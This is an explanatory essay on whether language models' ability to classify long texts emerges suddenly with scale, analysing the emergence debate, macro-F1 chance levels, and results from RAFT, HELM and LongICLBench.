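# Why long-text classification can stay near chance until language models are large: sudden emergence, gradual progress and score floors

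## Few labels, long texts and the claim that abilities appear suddenly

Text classification means sorting texts into given classes, such as toxic and harmless comments, or contracts with and without an unfair clause. For a long time it required training a program on thousands of labelled examples. Large language models, which learn from raw text to predict what comes next, made it seem possible to do the same job with a few dozen. But on some tasks, models of several sizes scored no better than random guessing, and then a larger model of the same design scored well above it.

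*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports an early case. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One of the tests, ANLI, uses sentence pairs chosen to be hard for machines. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. The seven smaller models all scored about 33%, although the largest of them had a hundred times the parameters of the smallest. On the third round of the test, the 175-billion-parameter model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best specialised system, a gain of about seven points with a reported standard deviation of 1.2. Researchers still disagree about what the seven smaller models had learned, which may have been nothing useful for the task or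 something the score could not register.

### How a language model sorts texts

A language model takes in text as tokens, which in GPT-3 average about 0.7 of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To make it classify, the tester rewrites the job as a text to continue. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model with 530 billion parameters, has a typical example. The prompt contains two sentences that share a word, then a question asking whether the word has the same use in both, then "Answer:". The testers compare the probability of "yes" as the next word with the probability of "no", and the higher one counts as the model's answer. In general, for a text $x$ and a set of labels $Y$, the prediction is

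$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x).$$

Small choices in how labels are named and scored can affect the results. Brown and colleagues gave the classes meaningful names ("True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0), and for most tasks they compared probabilities per token so that a label would not score lower just because it was long.

A language model can learn from labelled examples in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on the examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands for each task. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the tester instead puts the labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the new text. This is called zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot prompting, depending on the number of examples in the prompt.

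In-context learning is difficult with long texts because the labelled examples and the text to classify must all fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. That is enough for dozens of sentence-length examples, but for only one labelled document of 500 words plus another of that length to classify. Fifty such documents would need about 36,000 tokens. The RAFT benchmark supplies fifty labelled examples per task, and in its four tasks with long inputs, most of them would not fit in such a prompt. Brown and colleagues also suspected that processing text in only one direction might hurt GPT-3 on tasks that involve "carefully considering a long passage and then generating a very short answer", a description that fits long-text classification.

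"Scale" covers three quantities that usually grow together: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the computation spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). As scale grows, the pretraining loss falls. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of general text, averaged over $N$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

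A language model's loss in predicting text falls very regularly, close to a power law $L \approx aC^{-b}$ in the computation $C$, so every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the loss by about the same factor. Brown and colleagues extended the known trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations from it. The ANLI scores were surprising because the same models predicted text better with each increase in size but did not improve on the task.

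Whether a score shows progress depends on the metric. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label, and a program that picks among $k$ labels with equal probability has an expected accuracy of $1/k$. When one class is rare, researchers often prefer macro-F1. For each class, they compute precision $P$, the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall $R$, the share of texts in the class that were given the label. Macro-F1 is the average of $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ over the classes, with equal weight for each. Suppose 90 of 100 comments are harmless and 10 are toxic. Labeling them by coin toss gives an accuracy of about 50% and a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Labeling every comment "harmless" gives 90% and about 0.47, even though this method ignores the text. Readers therefore need to know the metric and how common each class is to interpret "near chance".

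### The 2022 definition and its evidence

The common name for this pattern, emergence, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For prompted tasks, their criterion was that scores stay at the random level up to some scale and then rise well above it. They compared this to a phase transition in physics, a change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by studying the smaller system.

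Their evidence was a survey of published results. The table below gives five entries from their list, each with the next smaller model they record for the same family. Gopher came from DeepMind and PaLM from Google. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Ability | Where Wei and colleagues place its appearance | Training FLOPs | Next smaller model in the family | Ratio of sizes |
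|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13B parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B | 1.9 |
| Toxicity classification | Gopher, 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4B | 5 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 13 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 39 |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B | 9 |

The last column should be read with some caution because the Gopher family has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. A sudden jump and a steady rise over that range would produce the same two points on the graph.

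The survey also covered BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Two of the survey's authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly with scale, and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat guessing. The other 40 were too noisy or fitted none of these groups. They acknowledged that what counts as "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. Tasks that their contributors had tagged "context length" were among those with a large share of flat curves, and this is the survey's closest evidence on long documents.

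Two entries in the table are plain classification tasks. One is toxicity detection, for which *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher models of different sizes on comments from the CivilComments dataset. The metric was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models did about as badly as guessing, or worse, while the 280-billion-parameter model reached about 0.76 with twenty examples in the prompt. Rae and colleagues wrote only that the ability increases with scale, and they added that even their best result was well below that of classifiers built for the purpose. The later survey set the threshold at 7.1 billion parameters. An ability that has "emerged" in this sense is above chance but may still be too weak to use.

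In Word in Context (WiC), the yes-or-no task from the prompt described above, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing earns 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, and Brown and colleagues reported that several rewordings of the question did not help. They blamed the model's one-directional design and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with more computation than GPT-3, also stayed at chance when given one example. PaLM later scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's computation and without the proposed change of design, though its 62-billion-parameter version had not. Before that result, it would have been reasonable to conclude that scaling this kind of model would never solve WiC. Wei and colleagues used the task as their main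 example of a failure that more scale overcame.

Other results from the same history fit a simple size threshold less well. The 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* was nearly as large as PaLM, and scored 48.6% on WiC with no example, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. The same model therefore scored at chance or above it depending on the prompt. BERT-Large, an older model with some 300 million parameters, reached 69.6% after fine-tuning. Small models could thus learn the distinction when trained on it, but they could not do WiC from a prompt.

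Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and that better data, training or architecture can lower it. They listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing while GPT-3, at 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, at 137 billion, did not. Fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only from 68 billion parameters upwards, but another group later got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

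They also considered whether the scoring method creates the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve steadily on the parts without its score rising until it gets them all right in the same answer. They accepted this explanation for tasks such as arithmetic but called it incomplete at best, because the same pattern appears in classification, where the answer is a single label and there is no partial solution to reward. This is a strong objection to the partial-credit argument, but it is weaker against other ways in which a score can hide progress. A model also assigns a probability to each label, and accuracy ignores the size of that probability.

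### Two readings of a flat line

One view is that the threshold is real because some tasks may need a mechanism that is useless until it is complete. Wei and colleagues offered two intuitions for this. A problem with $l$ successive steps might require a network at least on the order of $l$ layers deep, and questions about facts might require enough parameters to store the facts. A model below the requirement would have no partial ability for a finer measurement to detect. For a long document, my guess is that the missing mechanism might be whatever connects one decisive sentence with a description of the classes a thousand tokens earlier. This view predicts that small models would perform at chance under every fair way of scoring them.

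The opposing view is that ability grows steadily but the score hides it. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* summarizes the argument, made by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that accuracy and exact match change in steps while underlying quantities, such as the probability of the correct token, change smoothly and predictably with scale. Suppose the right label for a text is "yes". A small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and a medium one gives it 0.45, so both answer "no". The medium model is much closer to the right answer, but its accuracy is the same. On this view, small models should look better when measured more finely, and Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss improve on six tasks whose scores were flat.

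### Three claims under one name

In this debate, "emergence" can mean that scores rise sharply with scale, that nobody could have predicted the rise, or that the model's inner workings change abruptly. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others, but they shouldn't.

A sharp curve is the easiest sign of sudden emergence to show, and the one that depends most on how the graph is drawn. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters scores 1%, one with 13 billion scores 8%, and one with 175 billion "suddenly" scores 80%. Yet the score rose eightfold when model size roughly doubled from 6 to 13 billion, and only tenfold when size then grew thirteenfold to 175 billion. With logarithmic scales on both axes, which show ratios, the curve flattens as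 models grow.

Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Training begins from random weights, and researchers seldom train more than one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds on synthetic tasks, including adding numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded. With the same data and settings, performance rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and jumped for others.

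These experiments also show that a sharp rise can be predictable. In the addition task, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size, so someone who had trained hundreds of models could have estimated the odds of success at the next size up, while someone with only one model of each size would have been surprised. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split between runs when they retrained 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, each with its final layer reset at random. Some copies then answered multiple-choice questions at the guessing rate or better, while others scored close to zero because they never produced a valid option. The two groups remained visible when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that scoring alone creates the jump. But the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below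 the size at which most did, so the visible jump did not mark the point where the skill became learnable.

The claim about inner workings is the one people outside machine learning tend to care about. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network forms new and simpler internal representations that account for its success. By that standard, a jump in accuracy is not evidence of emergence by itself, nor is it necessary, since the reorganisation can be gradual. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also objects that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds overlook the internal dynamics, though he is much readier to call those dynamics emergent. Researchers would have to examine a given classifier's internals to learn whether they changed suddenly, since neither argument can establish that.

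Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of small models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each, and gave the models simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens feed into a prediction, went from weighting positions almost evenly to concentrating on the relevant ones. When the researchers put the later attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, most of the missing performance appeared. The internal change in these models was therefore abrupt, and it was visible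 in a probability, which is a fine-grained measure.

Learning was abrupt in training time, however, and the moment varied at random from run to run. Larger models learned earlier on average and more reliably. All ten runs at 160 and at 410 million parameters learned to continue the sequence, while some smaller models never did. The change was therefore sudden but not tied to a fixed model size. In further experiments on artificial data, longer inputs turned steady learning into long plateaus followed by drops in the loss, and in the hardest settings the models made no progress at all. These tasks are far simpler than sorting documents, so it is a conjecture that the result applies there too. Still, Baherwani and colleagues isolated the difficulty of finding the few positions that matter in a long input, and a classifier faces the same difficulty when a single clause in a long document decides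 the label.

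## The RAFT benchmark: four long-text tasks with fifty labels each

Real documents are much messier than the artificial sequences in those experiments. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on classification work that people would otherwise have given to human research assistants. Four of its eleven tasks have long inputs. Only one of the four is a reasonably good example of small models guessing and a large one succeeding, though at first glance the results suggest a broader pattern. On that one task, a simple program that counts words did better than the large model.

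### Fifty labels and a hidden answer key

RAFT's tasks range from spotting complaints in tweets to sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Each comes with written instructions, descriptive label names and a total of fifty labelled examples, so many of the banking categories have no example. Alex and colleagues chose fifty based on their experience with Elicit, a research tool from the lab Ought, where several of them worked. People with a few thousand texts to sort were willing to label about fifty by hand. The examples are a random sample. Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT* explains that nobody tried to balance the classes, so a rare class may have only one or two examples.

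The test sets hold 28,712 texts, and their labels are private. Entrants upload predictions, and a leaderboard scores them once a week, using macro-F1 for each task and an unweighted average over the eleven tasks. The rules allow almost any method, including training on other data, using the unlabelled test texts and searching the web. RAFT provides no extra labelled texts for choosing a prompt or a setting. Some earlier few-shot results were inflated because researchers tuned their methods on far more labels than they advertised.

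The four long-input tasks differ a good deal in what they ask for:

- **NeurIPS impact statements (150 test texts).** In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required researchers to describe the broader impact of their work. The classifier must decide whether a statement mentions a harmful application of the research. An existing harm that the research would help to solve does not count, so alarming words alone do not settle the answer.
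- **OneStopEnglish (516).** Teachers rewrote articles from *The Guardian* at three levels for adults learning English. The classifier must name the level: elementary, intermediate or advanced.
- **Systematic review inclusion (2,243).** Researchers collected papers for a review of ways to increase charitable donations. The classifier must predict which papers passed the first screening. To pass, a paper had to be a systematic or similarly reproducible review itself, deal with gifts of money and not of time or blood, and be peer reviewed and in English.
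- **AI safety research (1,639).** The texts come from a bibliographic database on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The classifier must decide whether a work is research on making such AI safe. The instructions exclude a paper if its authors would probably have written it without that concern.

The "long" inputs in the review and safety tasks consist of a title, an abstract and some publication details, rarely more than a few hundred words in total. The newspaper articles are longer, and Alex and colleagues estimated that only one or two complete labelled articles would fit into GPT-3's context window.

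The tasks also differ in where the evidence is. One sentence may decide the label of an impact statement, but a classifier can judge an article's reading level from almost any paragraph, because vocabulary and sentence length reflect it throughout.

### The scores in 2021

The table below gives macro-F1 on the four tasks. GPT-Neo is an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, has 1.6 billion. All three language models learned from examples in the prompt, except in the "no examples" row, where GPT-3 had only the instructions.

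| | Impact statements | OneStopEnglish | Review inclusion | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | .857 | .646 | .468 | .609 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | .679 | .431 | .516 | .656 |
| AdaBoost | .626 | .475 | .506 | .556 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | .408 | .343 | .493 | .605 |
| GPT-2 (1.6B) | .561 | .245 | .492 | .612 |
| GPT-3, no examples | .572 | .323 | .027 | .362 |
| Plurality baseline | .353 | .164 | .493 | .344 |

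AdaBoost is a method from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers by weighted vote. Here it used 100 small decision trees, and its only input was how often each sequence of one to five words occurred in a text. The plurality baseline gives every text the most frequent label.

The crowd workers were not experts. They saw the same instructions and examples as the models and could search the web. Five workers labelled each text, and the most common answer was used. They labelled 100 texts per task, or 200 for the review task, where one class is very rare.

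Across all eleven tasks, the workers averaged .735, GPT-3 .627, AdaBoost .514, GPT-Neo .481 and GPT-2 .458. GPT-3 without examples averaged .292, below the plurality baseline's .331. Alex and colleagues named long inputs as one of GPT-3's two main weaknesses, along with tasks that have many classes. They suggested its context window might be part of the reason.

### What guessing earns on each task

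As the example of the toxic comments showed, macro-F1 has no single chance level. Suppose a share $s_c$ of the texts belongs to class $c$, and a program that ignores the text gives that label to a share $r_c$ of them at random. Its precision for the class will be about $s_c$ and its recall about $r_c$, so

$$F_{1,c} \approx \frac{2\,s_c\,r_c}{s_c + r_c}.$$

A program that gives every text the same label has $r_c = 1$ for that label and $r_c = 0$ for the others. If the label's true share is $p$ and there are $k$ classes, the program's macro-F1 is $2p/\big(k(1+p)\big)$. With two classes, this is $p/(1+p)$.

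This formula can be used to estimate how common the classes are in the private test sets. On the review task, the plurality baseline scored .493, and solving $p/(1+p) = .493$ gives $p \approx .97$. About 97% of the papers therefore failed the screening, and only about 62 of the 2,243 passed. A program that always answered "included" would score $.028/1.028 \approx .027$. GPT-3 got the same score without examples, so it apparently accepted every paper or nearly every one.

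The same calculation for all four tasks gives these values:

| Task | True share of the label the baseline gives | Score for giving it every time | Score for guessing all labels equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statements | 55% | .353 | .50 |
| OneStopEnglish | 33% | .164 | .33 |
| Review inclusion | 97% | .493 | .36 |
| AI safety research | 52% | .344 | .50 |

The expected macro-F1 of a program that ignores the text also has an upper limit. The average of the $F_{1,c}$ is largest when the program gives each label as often as it occurs, so that $r_c = s_c$. Each class then has an F1 of $s_c$, and since the shares add up to 1, the macro-F1 is $1/k$, which is .50 with two classes and .33 with three. A score clearly above that limit is evidence that the classifier used the text, but a score below it could come from either a biased guesser or a classifier with some real ability.

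### Reading level: the closest fit

OneStopEnglish comes closest to the pattern in the 2022 definition of emergence. GPT-2 scored .245, well below the limit of .33 for guessing. GPT-Neo scored .343, above the limit but by less than the sampling error. Only GPT-3, at .431, scored clearly above it.

The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-Neo may not reflect any learning about reading levels. A program that ignored the articles, called 84% of them "intermediate" and split the rest evenly between the other two levels would score about .245. One that ignored the articles but spread its answers evenly over all three levels would score .33. A model can therefore gain nearly .1 on this task just by losing a bias towards one label.

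The model sizes do not fit a threshold well either. GPT-Neo has 1.7 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and scored .098 higher, while GPT-3 has 65 times as many as GPT-Neo and scored .088 higher. If size were the cause, the smaller increase in size would have produced the larger gain in score. Other differences between the models seem more likely to account for much of the improvement.

Of these results, AdaBoost's score of .475 is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the task needs a large model. AdaBoost beat GPT-3 even though it had no information about English beyond the fifty labelled articles. Word counts from those articles are evidently enough to separate the levels to some extent. A small system can therefore do part of the task, but the small language models failed to learn it from a prompt, and GPT-3 only partly succeeded. The task is still not easy, since the crowd workers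 scored only .646.

### Screening papers when 97% fail

On the review task, every system that saw examples scored between .492 and .516, and the crowd workers scored .468. Imbalance this strong pushes very different classifiers towards the same score, so these scores alone don't show that the task was impossible for models or people.

GPT-3's .516 is slightly above the .50 limit, but a classifier can reach that score while missing 60 of the 62 relevant papers. If it flagged 18 of the 2,243 papers and only two of those were relevant, its F1 would be .05 for the rare class and .983 for the common one, which average to .516.

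A classifier can be far more useful than one that rejects every paper and still have a lower macro-F1. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) tested ChatGPT on papers collected for five other reviews, all in software and systems engineering. On one of them, it accepted 86.9% of the relevant papers and rejected 66.6% of the irrelevant ones. At the same rates on RAFT's review task, it would find about 54 of the 62 relevant papers and leave a reviewer about 780 papers to read instead of 2,243. About 730 of those 780 would be irrelevant, so its F1 would be .13 for relevant papers and .80 for irrelevant ones. Its macro-F1 would be .46, below the .493 for rejecting everything.

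Balanced accuracy would show the difference. It averages the share of relevant papers and the share of irrelevant papers that a classifier labels correctly, so any strategy that ignores the text scores 50%, however rare one class is. ChatGPT scored 77% on that review and averaged 70% across the five, but its results varied widely. On one review it found only a third of the relevant papers.

The crowd workers' score of .468 may have a similar explanation. A random sample of 200 papers would contain only five or six that passed, so wrongly accepting a few others could pull the workers' score below the plurality baseline even if they recognised some of the relevant papers.

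The fifty labelled examples had the same problem. When Alex and colleagues tested AdaBoost on them, it scored .495 under every setting they tried. A classifier that rejects every paper gets that score when 49 of 50 papers fail, so the training set apparently contains only one paper that passed. GPT-3's prompts for this task had room for ten examples, and many of the prompts probably included no accepted paper. In those cases, the models had to work out what an acceptable paper looks like from the instructions alone. This task, in its reported form, is close to useless for judging whether ability grows suddenly with size.

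### Safety papers and impact statements

The smaller models did not stay near chance on the AI safety task. GPT-2 scored .612, GPT-Neo .605 and GPT-3 .656, all well above the limit of .50. The crowd workers scored .609, so a model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well as people without training in the field. GPT-3 scored only .362 without examples, close to the score for giving every text the same label, so a few labelled examples made far more difference here than a hundredfold increase in size.

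The small models may have succeeded partly because of how Alex and colleagues chose the examples. For each text, they used a separate search program to find the most similar of the fifty labelled texts, and put those in the prompt. If similar works tend to have the same label, a model can beat guessing by repeating the most common label in its prompt, without judging the new abstract. The records also contain other hints, such as a training example whose place of publication is the AI Alignment Forum, a website devoted to AI safety research.

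On the impact statements, GPT-2 scored .561, above the limit for guessing, while the larger GPT-Neo scored .408. That is between the scores for always giving one label and for guessing evenly, so GPT-Neo probably gave one answer most of the time. GPT-3 scored .679. BART, a much smaller model, scored .615 with no examples from the task. It had learned from other data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Alex and colleagues used that skill to match texts to labels. With only 150 test texts, small differences are unreliable because of sampling error, but a model far smaller than GPT-3 clearly could do better than guessing on this task.

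### How much of each document the models saw

None of the prompted models read the longer documents in full. Of the $T = 2{,}048$ tokens in GPT-3's window, the instructions take up $I$ and the separators between examples $S$, which leaves $E = T - I - S$. Alex and colleagues cut the text to be classified to at most $E/4$ tokens and each of the $N$ labelled examples to at most

$$\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{E}{N}.$$

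They truncated the text but never the label, and put the most informative fields first so that they would lose the least useful material.

Suppose the instructions and separators take 148 tokens, so that $E = 1{,}900$. The text to be classified gets 475 tokens, or roughly 330 words, and the examples share the other 1,425. Each example gets 285 tokens (about 200 words) if there are five, 142 (about 100 words) if there are ten, and 57 (about 40 words) if there are 25.

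Alex and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each task. They had GPT-3 predict the label of each of the fifty examples from the others and kept the $N$ that worked best. This gave five examples for OneStopEnglish and for the safety task, ten for the review task and 25 for the impact statements.

An impact statement cut to 40 words, including the paper's title, will often end before the sentence that determined its label. The prompt may then pair the label "mentions a harmful application" with a text that mentions none. Yet GPT-3 scored .740 with 25 such fragments and .571 with five longer examples. Perhaps the fragments still showed GPT-3 what kind of text and answer to expect. Fifty texts may also have been too few to identify the best number of examples, since the scores of .559 with ten examples and .643 with 49 do not fit a smooth trend.

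Truncation probably did less harm to OneStopEnglish, where the first 330 words show the reading level about as well as the rest. In the safety and review tasks, most abstracts fit within 475 tokens. Because GPT-3 classified only excerpts and abstracts, its scores show little about whether a larger model is better at finding and using evidence deep inside a long document.

The rule shortened GPT-2's examples more, because its window holds only 1,024 tokens. Alex and colleagues gave the smaller models as many examples as GPT-3 and acknowledged that fewer, longer ones might have worked better. If GPT-2 had 900 tokens left after the instructions, the rule would cut each of its 25 impact statements to 27 tokens, or about 19 words. When a larger model also has a larger window, we can't tell from the scores how much each advantage helped. AdaBoost, which has no window, used the full text of all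 fifty examples, and this may be one reason for its lead on OneStopEnglish.

### Other differences between the models

The RAFT results do not isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 were built by two organisations and trained on different collections of text. RAFT also has no result for any model of this kind between 2.7 and 175 billion parameters. This gap is even wider than the one in the Gopher family, and it leaves the same doubt about how performance changed in between.

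The prompt also made a great difference with the model held fixed. Alex and colleagues tried several designs on the fifty labelled texts, with these macro-F1 scores for GPT-3:

| Prompt for GPT-3 | OneStopEnglish | AI safety research | Impact statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random examples, generic instructions | .184 | .462 | .476 |
| 20 random examples, task-specific instructions | .231 | .480 | .566 |
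| 20 most similar examples, task-specific instructions | .454 | .696 | .635 |
| 5 most similar examples, task-specific instructions | .528 | .672 | .571 |

With random examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored below the limit for guessing on both OneStopEnglish and the safety task. If Alex and colleagues had tested only random examples, GPT-3 would have looked no better than a small model on these tasks. Choosing similar examples took it well above the limit on both. On OneStopEnglish, its best prompt scored .344 higher than its worst, a larger gap than the .186 between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the test set. The prompt scores are noisy because they come from fifty texts, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of .344.

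Similar examples help with reading levels, perhaps because each article exists in three versions. The closest match among the fifty examples will sometimes be the same story at another level, and comparing two versions directly is much easier than judging one article alone.

On the review task, however, similar examples lowered GPT-3's score from .495 to .419. A classifier that rejects every paper would score .495, so GPT-3 may have begun to accept some papers, most of them wrongly.

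### Later models on RAFT

The first system to pass the crowd workers' average was fine-tuned on the fifty labels. It scored 75.8% against the workers' 73.5%, according to *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). The broadest comparison of prompted models comes from HELM, a Stanford University project that ran 30 models from many developers through the same tests. HELM measured accuracy on RAFT instead of macro-F1, so its figures are not comparable with those from 2021.

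The models' overall accuracy had little to do with their size:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6B | at least 78% |
| J1-Grande | 17B | 80.0% |
| Anthropic-LM | 52B | 50.8% |
| Cohere xlarge | 52.4B | at least 78% |
| GLM | 130B | 85.8% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175B | 67.5% |
| J1-Jumbo | 178B | at least 78% |

The two J1 models are the most informative pair because they come from the same developer, AI21. The larger has ten times as many parameters but did no better. Anthropic's model was among the most accurate on HELM's other tests, so its 50.8% is unlikely to reflect a general lack of ability. A mismatch between the model and the prompt format seems a more plausible explanation.

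On OneStopEnglish, one of the long-input tasks, GPT-J had the best result, 62.5%, although it is one of the smaller models, with 6 billion parameters. Most of the others scored below 30%, which is worse than guessing at random among the three levels. Those models varied widely in size, so a size threshold cannot explain the results, though GPT-J's score may owe something to luck because it is the best of 30.

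On the review task, GLM and some other models scored 97.5%, which is 39 out of 40. RAFT's test labels are private, so HELM probably tested its models on part of the fifty labelled examples, only one of which is a paper that passed. On 40 texts that included this paper, a model that rejected everything would score exactly 97.5%. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, scored 40.8%, so it must have accepted many papers that the human reviewers had rejected. HELM's figures do not show whether it also accepted the one that passed.

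GLM led text-davinci-002 by 19 points on RAFT overall. About five of those points came from the review task, where a model could earn GLM's score without reading the papers. Rejecting all 40 texts in that task would have earned only .49 under macro-F1.

HELM dropped RAFT from its regular tests. The results Stanford (2024) posted for an October 2024 release cover law, medicine, mathematics and translation, but not RAFT. Most task-by-task results are therefore for models from 2022 or earlier. Any new results would also need careful interpretation, because the correct labels for three of the four long-input tasks are available elsewhere online and a recent model may have seen them in training. The impact statements are the exception, but 150 test texts are enough to detect only fairly large differences between models.

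## Later tests of long-text classification, after context windows grew

RAFT's prompts cut documents short, so a low score could mean either that the model was too small or that it saw too little of the text. By 2024, some open models with 7 billion parameters had context windows of 32,000 tokens or more. Researchers could then ask whether low scores came from the length of the input, the number of classes, the scarcity of labeled examples or the size of the model.

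A prompt can be long because it contains many short examples or because each document is long. Almost all of the later tests cover only one of these cases, and their results differ.

### Many classes in one long prompt

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*, tested 15 models on the benchmark LongICLBench. It combines six older datasets with 28 to 174 classes each. One of them, BANKING77, is like RAFT's task of sorting bank customers' questions. In another, the model names the relationship between two people or things in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. The prompt contains one to five examples of every class, so its length ranges from about 2,000 to 50,000 tokens. The examples are short, averaging 28 to 226 tokens. Li and colleagues used 500 test texts per dataset, spread evenly over the classes.

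The hardest dataset is Discovery. Each text is a pair of sentences, and the model has to identify which of 174 linking words or phrases, such as "however", originally joined them.

The table compares four of the datasets at nearly the same prompt length. Scores are accuracy for BANKING77 and Discovery, and F1 for the other two. The last column gives the best specialised system that Li and colleagues list.

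| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class | Prompt tokens | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-7B | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 (bank questions) | 77 | 4 | 9,000 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 67.8 | 94.4 |
| TacRED (relations in news and web text) | 41 | 3 | 10,000 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 51.6 | 76.8 |
| DialogRE (relations in dialogue) | 36 | 1 | 8,000 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 24.0 | 77.1 |
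| Discovery (linking words) | 174 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 0 | 87.4 |

GPT-4-turbo's score falls from 83.5 to 1.5 while the prompt length hardly changes, so length alone cannot explain the failures. The number of classes doesn't explain them either, since GPT-4-turbo did far better with 77 kinds of bank question than with 36 relationships in dialogue. The rows also differ in the number of examples per class, but with only one example per class GPT-4-turbo still scored 73.5 on BANKING77 and 74.4 on TacRED. The tasks must also differ in difficulty. A bank customer's message about a lost card nearly names its category, but when the task is to choose the word that links two sentences, several words may fit.

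Longer prompts hurt some models. On BANKING77, Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 62.6 with a 4,000-token prompt to 26.0 with a 14,000-token prompt, although its context window held 200,000 tokens. But GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 73.5 to 84.4 as its prompt grew from 2,000 tokens to 14,000. Longer prompts also contain more labelled examples, so each score reflects both the benefit of more examples and the harm from greater length.

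LongICLBench provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because nearly all the open models have 6 or 7 billion parameters and the sizes of the commercial ones are secret. It shows that scores can vary widely among models of the same size. Three of the open models are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that different groups adapted to long inputs in different ways. With five examples per class on BANKING77, they scored 77.2, 32.6 and 0.

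A score of zero is below chance. Guessing among 77 classes, or giving the same label every time, would score 1.3%, or six or seven correct answers out of 500. The model that scored zero was probably not producing valid labels. Several other models also scored zero on BANKING77, and we can't judge from those scores whether the models could distinguish one kind of bank question from another.

On Discovery, where random guessing scores 0.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model clearly above chance, and its score fell from 14.0 to 2.8 as Li and colleagues added examples. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 87.4, so the sentence pairs contain enough information to predict the label. But the dataset has at least 10,000 examples of each linking word for fine-tuning, while the longest prompt had 870 examples in all. A fairer comparison with in-context learning would fine-tune BERT on the same 870 examples.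 The near-zero scores are also poor evidence about current systems, because the prompted models all date from 2024 or earlier and nobody appears to have published a Discovery score for a newer frontier model.

Li and colleagues also grouped the examples in the TacRED prompt by class. The texts and the prompt's length stayed the same, but performance fell by 20.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of the smaller models handled only the classes placed last in the prompt.

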